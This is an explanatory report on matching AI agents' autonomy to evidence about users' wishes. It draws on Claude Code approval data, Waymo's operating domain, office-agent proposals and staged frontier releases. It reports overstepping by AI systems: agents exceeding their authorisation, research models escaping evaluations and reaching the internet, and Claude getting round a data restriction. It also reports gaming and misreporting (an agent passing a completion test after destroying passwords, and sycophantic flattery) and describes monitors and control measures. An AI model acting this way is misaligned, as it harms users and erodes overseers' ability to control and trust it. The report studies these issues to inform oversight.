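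People may have wanted some of the unrequested actions they approved. Nobody had told the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but at least 84% of each group allowed it when asked. Far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Because people can welcome an action they didn't request, the share of unrequested actions they block is an imperfect measure of how well they protect their own wishes.

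Approvals are therefore a poor way to teach an agent what its user wants. *Hedwig* (2026) describes an experimental coding agent that learns from past approvals how often to check in. Its tests used simulated users with consistent habits, including a cautious one who always refused certain kinds of change. A real user who approves 97% of prompts may teach such an agent little about which changes they want.

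Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Rejecting a plan can mean just asking for a change, so this doesn't mean that 39% of plans are bad. But a plan describes an approach to the whole task, so users can compare it with what they had in mind, and the agent can learn something about their wishes from a correction. If an agent can ask only a limited number of questions, its developer might do better to use them on plans than on individual commands.

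### Actions that can be undone

Version control, like keeping deleted files for a month, allows the agent a wider scope of action without any new evidence about values. But it restores only what the developer has saved to it, and only if someone notices the mistake. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for a clean-up task, it often edited files that recorded the state of the system instead. Restoring such a file doesn't necessarily reverse what other programs did after reading the edited version.

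Developers can also make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, the project's settings make the same command delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

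Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in isolation and records what it changed. Another model then compares the effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves them and otherwise restores the snapshot. Of 682 tasks in which carelessly following a request causes harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper can't take back a message that has left the computer, so it runs commands without network access. The reviewing model no longer has to guess a command's effects, but it still has to decide whether the user wanted them.

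Irreversible actions appear to be uncommon. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged that 0.8% of almost a million actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions came from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, not from Claude Code. Even so, if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

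### Whether agents have earned more autonomy

The same study examined how people and Claude Code share control. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 stops, these were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
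| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In 59% of the stops, Claude is offering a choice between approaches, clarifying a vague request or seeking approval. All of these at least partly concern what the user wants, so Claude often recognises that it doesn't know. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Auto mode, which came later, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, so the February figures may overstate how often it asks now.

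Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

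A long record without trouble is evidence that serious mistakes are rare. By the calculation that the folder's tester used, 750 sessions without a serious mistake rule out a rate above about 0.4% per session. But that holds only for mistakes the user would have noticed and while the work stays the same, so a developer who moves from a private prototype to a system with paying customers needs new evidence.

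Anthropic goes further and argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites three findings:

- The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so greater capability alone probably doesn't explain the change.
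- Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.
- METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure isn't directly comparable with session length. A bigger problem for the coverage rule is that these findings concern endurance and task success, which are mostly evidence of competence. In the tidying task by Qu and colleagues, the agent that destroyed the only copy of the passwords still passed the completion test because it had also removed the rubbish. A success rate can double without such mistakes becoming less common.

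Qu and colleagues' results also suggest that giving an agent less autonomy doesn't necessarily reduce how much work it finishes. On their 500 main tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its authorisation in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a rival system that asks before it continues. Averaged over the three models that both systems ran, OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks and Claude Code about 70%, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that exceeded the time limit.

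Anthropic would need a different measurement to show that users are holding back an agent that already knows their wishes. It could take a random sample of the questions Claude asks, record what Claude would have done without an answer before the user replies, and compare that with what the user chose. If the two nearly always matched for one kind of work, such as choosing how to organise tests, Claude could stop asking about it. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that the two would not match for many other decisions.

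## Robotaxis confined to tested conditions, and proposals to do the same for AI agents

Claude Code takes its limits from what the user says during a session, but a robotaxi company has to set limits before the car picks up its first passenger. It does this with an *operational design domain*, a list of the conditions in which the car is designed and permitted to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. This is the most developed practice of tying an automated system's scope of action to evidence. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has had to describe its domain to regulators.

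### How Waymo's domain works

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, must both approve the domain. In a statement to the commission, Waymo (2026) describes a domain that includes every type of road a taxi or delivery service would use, from freeways and city streets to rural roads. The approvals of March and November 2025 differed only in the area they covered. Because so many road types are allowed, much of the restriction is geographic.

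InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* reports that the cars can drive at up to the posted speed limit, which is 65 miles an hour in some places, and may exceed it only for safety in extraordinary circumstances. Expanding the domain can also require new evidence about passengers. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan because its domain had grown.

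Restricting a car to a domain is only useful if the car does something safe when it can't continue there. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a system that drives in traffic jams. The system prompts the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond in time, makes a controlled stop in its lane. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition* by itself, typically by stopping.

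When a situation is merely confusing, a Waymo car can contact a remote worker for information about its surroundings. This form of deferral depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Stopping also has risks, since another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Waymo includes such collisions in its crash figures.

### Opening a new city or a freeway

In a new city, Waymo first maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It then removes the drivers and carries its own employees before opening the service to the public.

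Waymo completed the later steps in San Diego in about three months. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon drive there without a specialist, with employees as the first passengers. Aere (2026) reported the final approval on 21 August in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*. By early September, Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up, and its service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Diego could hail a ride (*From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

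Waymo took longer to offer driverless rides on freeways. It had driven millions of miles on them with a specialist present when it announced, in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), that it would carry employees on Phoenix freeways without one. It began carrying paying riders on freeways 22 months later, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). In August 2026, Waymo was still preparing to test driverless cars on freeways in Dallas, where the public could already ride in them on other streets.

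Waymo also limits who may ride. It let teenagers travel alone in Phoenix before extending this to Nashville, where riders aged 13 to 17 need an account linked to a parent's or guardian's. The driving task is the same when the passenger is a teenager, but the company has to know what parents will accept and how to help a passenger in difficulty.

Waymo tests its software in simulation before it begins driverless service in a new domain. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers assemble a set of scenarios for the domain, simulate each one and compare the rates of collisions and serious injuries with criteria set in advance. They also record how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. To map where an AI's knowledge of human values has been checked, a tester could likewise record which kinds of decision earlier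 tests did not cover.

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo continues to monitor its cars after launch to see whether they still meet the standards it used to approve them.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

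| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

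*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a simple test for results like these, called a *positive risk balance*:

*k* × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate)

Here *k* is a safety factor, and the system has to pass at each level of injury separately, so fewer minor injuries can't make up for more deaths. Waymo's figures for all injuries would pass with *k* as high as 5.6.

The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts them to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It counts every crash in which something hits one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human figure for injuries because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead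 of 82%.

Waymo does this analysis itself, but it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The comparison includes drunk and distracted human drivers, so it shows that the cars are safer than existing traffic, but not necessarily safer than a careful driver. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Another limitation that analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026), is that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

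The evidence also doesn't cover the whole domain. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, although it already carries the public there. None of the five areas gets much snow, but Denver, which Waymo began to open in September, gets a lot. Until Waymo has a crash record in such places, it relies on its simulations and staged tests.

Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing automated cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back until they were much safer.

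### A failure inside the approved domain

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. School buses use ordinary streets at ordinary times of day, so limits on area, road type, speed or weather would not have prevented this. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that US regulators had already opened investigations in 2024 and 2025 into alleged traffic violations by Waymo's cars.

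The crash figures could not have revealed the problem either, because they don't count a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone. But few parents would accept a driver who did this regularly, even one who had not yet hit anyone. The recall shows that developers can list and test a car's operating conditions and still miss a situation that matters a great deal to people. It doesn't show that the software lacked knowledge of what parents want, because the cause may have been poor perception or a badly designed rule.

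*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* mentions another such harm, a pet cat that a Waymo car killed in San Francisco. The death upset people but doesn't count as an injury crash. Regulation is also vague about such harms. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules for automated driving both use human driving as the baseline but don't make clear how to deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

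Waymo could look for such gaps by showing parents, cyclists and other residents a random sample of crash-free drives and asking what they objected to. This would directly test whether the car's behaviour matches people's values, which the crash comparison tests only for injuries.

### Operational domains for an office agent

Several researchers want to apply the idea to AI systems that don't drive. Their proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same product, such as an office agent that answers a company's email and pays its invoices.

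Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model without specifying where and how people will use it. She proposes describing each use in five categories: its field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the assets at risk. Assessors then look for hazards in combinations of these. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards and rate it again, until no unacceptable risk remains.

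For the office agent, one hazard is a fraudulent email claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account. The field is finance, the harm enters through the agent's input, and the asset at risk is money. Assessors might rate the loss as moderate and the likelihood as "occasional". If the company allows payments only to accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone, the likelihood might fall to "remote". Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating these likelihoods for AI systems is an unsolved problem, so the ratings may be little more than informed guesses.

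She also objects to treating alignment with human values as a measure of safety, because a system can do exactly what its users intend and still harm other people. The office agent might know that its manager likes to pay small suppliers as late as possible. If the tester checked the agent's knowledge of values only against the manager's preferences, late payment would pass, so the tester also needs to consider the suppliers.

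### A certified set of situations

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain mathematically as a certified subset of *W*, the set of all situations the agent could reach. Any guarantee about the agent's behaviour lapses once it leaves this subset, even if the agent can still physically do the job.

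The subset depends on legitimacy as well as on physical conditions and what the system can observe. In one of their examples, a robot can navigate a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. Similarly, the office agent may still be connected to the bank after the manager who delegated payments to it has left the company. The payment would go through, but the agent is outside its domain because nobody with authority has approved the arrangement.

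They propose three checks, each at the point when the necessary information becomes available:

- Before the agent acts, software compares its plan with the user's intent, the organisation's policies and ethical rules.
- Once the agent has information about the current situation, a separate check decides whether that situation is in the certified subset. It also sets how much freedom the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint.
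- While the agent acts, a monitor corrects or stops it if it is about to break a limit.

The office agent might therefore be allowed to pay known suppliers up to £500, but have to stop for review after 20 payments. If the accounting system went offline, the agent could still draft emails but not pay anyone.

Bensalem and colleagues calculate how safe the combination would be. They use illustrative probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% that the three checks do their jobs. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up:

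P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77

If the earlier checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the later checks succeed more often, and the overall success rate could be 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. About one task in seven would still go wrong, which is far too many for payments. These figures are for an imaginary care robot, but they show how much better each check would have to be. The developer would also have to remeasure the probabilities after changing the underlying model.

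The check on the plan needs most of the value knowledge in this design, because it has to recognise what the user intends and what is ethical. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to translate informal wishes into rules that software can verify. The office agent can therefore learn from a certified domain that it has authority to pay, but not whether the company would want this particular invoice paid.

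### Levels and certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. They define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the office agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Find an invoice or suggest wording when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Answer some emails while the user answers others, and hand over any task on request |
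| 3 | Consultant | Plan and do the work, but ask which suppliers matter most |
| 4 | Approver | Work alone except when it needs a password or approval for a major payment |
| 5 | Observer | Send and pay without asking, while the user can only read the log or switch it off |

A company could choose level 4 for routine email and level 2 for payments. Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the range of tools it has. An agent that can only read invoices might do less damage running unsupervised all day than one that often checks with a person but can empty the bank account.

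Under the proposal, a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company would issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run private tests. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if, for example, it gave the office agent access to a second bank account.

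To find an agent's level, the certifier would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it didn't reach the required success rate, a person would give approvals, then advice, then more direct help until it did. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends mainly on its competence. An agent that paid every invoice correctly but offended the suppliers it wrote to could still reach the required rate alone, unless the definition of success included their reactions.

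The levels also depend on people taking their role seriously. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping". If the manager approves every payment without reading it, the agent is certified at level 4 but in practice operates at level 5.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

A car can measure its position and speed, and almost everyone agrees that injuries are bad. Miles driven are a natural unit for counting failures, and police records show how often human drivers fail. The office agent has none of these advantages. Two invoices may have the same supplier, amount and due date even though the company owes one and is disputing the other, and managers may disagree about whether a blunt reply to a customer was good.

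Roads, like offices, present an open-ended range of situations, as the school buses show. Waymo lists broad conditions and relies on a very large number of miles to sample what happens within them. An office agent could also build up a large sample, but more emails won't help if the failures among them go unrecorded. Detecting those failures is the greater difficulty, because a car's sensors register nearly every collision, while a company may never learn that an email lost it a customer.

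Evidence about robotaxis also transfers better from place to place than evidence about AI agents. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An injury counts the same in every city, whereas a reply that suits one company's customers may be wrong for another's, so an agent's record at one company is weaker evidence about how it will do at the next. The folder tester's calculation implies that it takes about 3,000 checked payments without a mistake to show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong. A company that makes 20 payments a day would need 150 working days to collect them, and might have to start again after a change of policy.

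An office agent has to recognise from a conversation that it has left its domain, whereas a robotaxi can compare its position with a map. A customer's complaint about a late delivery can turn into a legal threat partway through. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests by Lei and colleagues in which leading language models missed 12% of requests outside their assigned field, and 71% when the requests were disguised. A company that relied on the model alone to detect the boundary would therefore often fail to enforce it.

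### Narrow products built on general models

Khlaaf replies that nobody has to certify a general model for every possible task, since developers can assess each use separately. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles. She thinks insisting on solving the general problem first would be unproductive.

This works well for much of what the office agent does. A company could let it pay an invoice only if the invoice matches an order, an employee has confirmed the delivery, the bank details are unchanged and the amount is below £500. Ordinary software can enforce these conditions, as it does for some of a coding agent's permissions, so the model doesn't have to detect when a payment falls outside them. Accountants already reconcile payments with orders, which would reveal many mistakes.

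An invoice could meet every condition even though the company was withholding payment over a dispute. Like the school bus, the dispute would be an important fact missing from the list. If employees recorded disputes in the accounting system, software could check for them too. The company could find other omissions by asking the people responsible to review a sample of payments that met every condition.

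Email is harder to divide up this way. A company could let the agent confirm meetings and send copies of invoices, because employees can easily agree on the correct reply. Agreeing on how to answer an angry customer or negotiate a late payment is harder, so people would handle those tasks until the company had a way to judge the agent's replies, even if the model could write them fluently.

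## Releasing frontier models in stages

Companies that develop general-purpose models also widen access step by step, as Waymo does when it opens a new city. In this practice, called *staged deployment*, each step depends on evidence from the one before. OpenAI made it well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in convincing English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In February, OpenAI published only a version with 124 million, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

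Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was, how extremists might adapt the model, and whether software could detect its output. OpenAI reported the results in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

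Critics thought the delay did more harm than good. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI did. The finding of little misuse was weak evidence, since people who use a model to write spam have no reason to report it.

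OpenAI used the staged release of GPT-2 to learn how much harm people could do with it. The model only produced text, so knowing what people wanted mattered much less than it would for an AI that takes actions of its own.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now applies controls long before the public can use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main protections:

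| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work outside those environments | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Public release | General use | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation |

OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It tightened these controls after a research model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

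On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it pauses the work automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet.

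Letting staff use a model greatly increases the risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as evading a security restriction. Others replay records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to show how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

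Other conditions depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

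These thresholds have already slowed OpenAI's work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had paused some training of its latest model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

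The Critical rating required stronger safeguards but did not prevent Astra's release. OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

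This decision comes closer to the coverage rule than any of OpenAI's other release decisions, because it depended on whether the model stayed within what people had asked it to do. But OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour, which doesn't establish how well the model understood its users' wishes.

### Safety cases

OpenAI would like to base such decisions on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already have to produce them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable.

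The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents. A safety case could also cover the AI's knowledge of human values. For example, the developer of the office agent might claim that it pays only invoices the company wants paid. A reviewed sample of the agent's payments would support that claim, but evidence that it can't escape from its computing environment would not.

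### Anthropic's delay, pause and waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three restrictions on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It follows a September essay in which he called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long initial phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security and needed time to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay.

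Second, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Third, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so this wait limits what a model does inside the company. Amodei suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

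Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect if the company keeps applying it to new models while AI speeds up its own development:

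| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Delaying a capability is useful if it gives people time to prepare. Under the coverage rule, however, the delay would justify giving a model more freedom only if somebody used the 14 days to compare what the model does with what the people it works for want.

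### Restrictions after unexpected behaviour

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting round a restriction on data. Anthropic reduced its models' access in October 2026 after discovering these cases. US government agencies ran some of the sites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

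The main examples involved ordinary tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of the failures, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls *persistence*. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

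Anthropic narrowed what Claude could do after finding evidence of a problem, as a developer would under the coverage rule. But it removed one tool from every kind of evaluation, whether or not Claude had misbehaved in it, and the conditions for restoring access concern security and monitoring. The restriction also makes the evaluations less like Claude's work for customers, so their results may be a poorer guide to how Claude behaves there.

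The incidents don't show whether Claude misunderstood what people wanted or knew and carried on anyway. A tester could describe one of the tasks to the same model in a new session and ask, without hinting at the answer, what the website's owner would allow. If the model correctly predicts that the owner would object, Anthropic needs to change how the model acts on that knowledge. If it doesn't, it probably lacks the knowledge.

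Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and on classifiers that check for misbehaviour.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct addresses persistence by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it.

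To follow this rule, a model still has to recognise what counts as a rule. If the tidying agent can't open a subfolder, a colleague may have locked it to protect the contents, or the disk may be faulty. Trying another way in is reasonable if the disk is faulty, but not if someone locked the folder. To decide which is more likely, the agent needs to know something about what the team wants to protect.

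### What companies measure at each gate

The conditions described so far require very different kinds of evidence:

| Gate or restriction | What the company measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | Potential for misuse, and signs of actual misuse |
| OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | Dangerous capability, and the safeguards against it |
| OpenAI's move from research to staff use | Behaviour in alignment tests, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
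| OpenAI's move from staff use to public release | Behaviour in further alignment tests, protection against misuse, and alerts from staff use |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Protection against misuse |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing specified beyond the passage of time |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Security and monitoring |
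| Microsoft's draft code | Nothing yet, since it only sets out required behaviour |

None of these gates measures a model's knowledge of what people want in each area of use. Alignment tests come closest, because a model that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions does something most people would object to. But they cover only the kinds of misconduct the developer has thought of, so a model could pass them all and still not know that a team would miss an old contract.

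*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 policies are about managing catastrophic risks, and a company can reduce those risks without knowing how its model treats, for example, an angry customer.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. Manipulation is harder to define than a successful cyberattack, partly because it depends on whether people would accept the way a model influenced them, and a tester needs to know something about their values to judge that.

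OpenAI could use one of its existing evaluations, which replays past programming work, to measure how well a new model knows what people value. It could ask the people who set the tasks whether the model did what they wanted, and report the results separately for each kind of task. If they nearly always approved of how the model organised software tests but often objected to what it deleted, the model could work alone on tests and ask before deleting anything. This feedback is more useful now that OpenAI's revised Model Spec relies more on judgment, because testers have fewer detailed rules to check the model against.

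### What people learn only from use

Testing before release can't reveal every preference, because people often don't know what they will mind until it happens. A team might agree that an agent should give files consistent names, then discover that nobody can find the documents they knew by their old names. The best argument for staged deployment is that it lets people make such discoveries while the system has few users and the mistakes are easy to undo.

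OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the staged release of a model built to pursue a task for a very long time. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's memory for instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor.

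OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but the replay used only a small set of cases, drawn from the failures that had guided the improvements. The monitor might still miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations introduce agents gradually and monitor them continuously, because nobody can anticipate all the risks.

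A small trial is likely to reveal only fairly common problems. If a model does something objectionable once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including a case, and someone still has to notice and report it.

Developers can get some of this evidence from past use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method predicts how often a new model will show certain behaviours after launch. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, and that the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a prediction of 10 cases in 100,000 conversations would mean a true figure of about 7 or 15. The method also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but it can only count behaviours someone has thought to look for.

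Users' reactions can mislead a developer too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The update flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had launched the update because the signals from users were positive. People may like each flattering answer and still object to a model that always flatters them. Developers therefore need to ask trial users about their experience over several weeks as well as about single answers.

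### Competition and use inside the company

Staged deployment delays a company's releases, and its competitors may not wait. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay "very substantial". He accepts that competition can drive standards down, but argues that it can also produce a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

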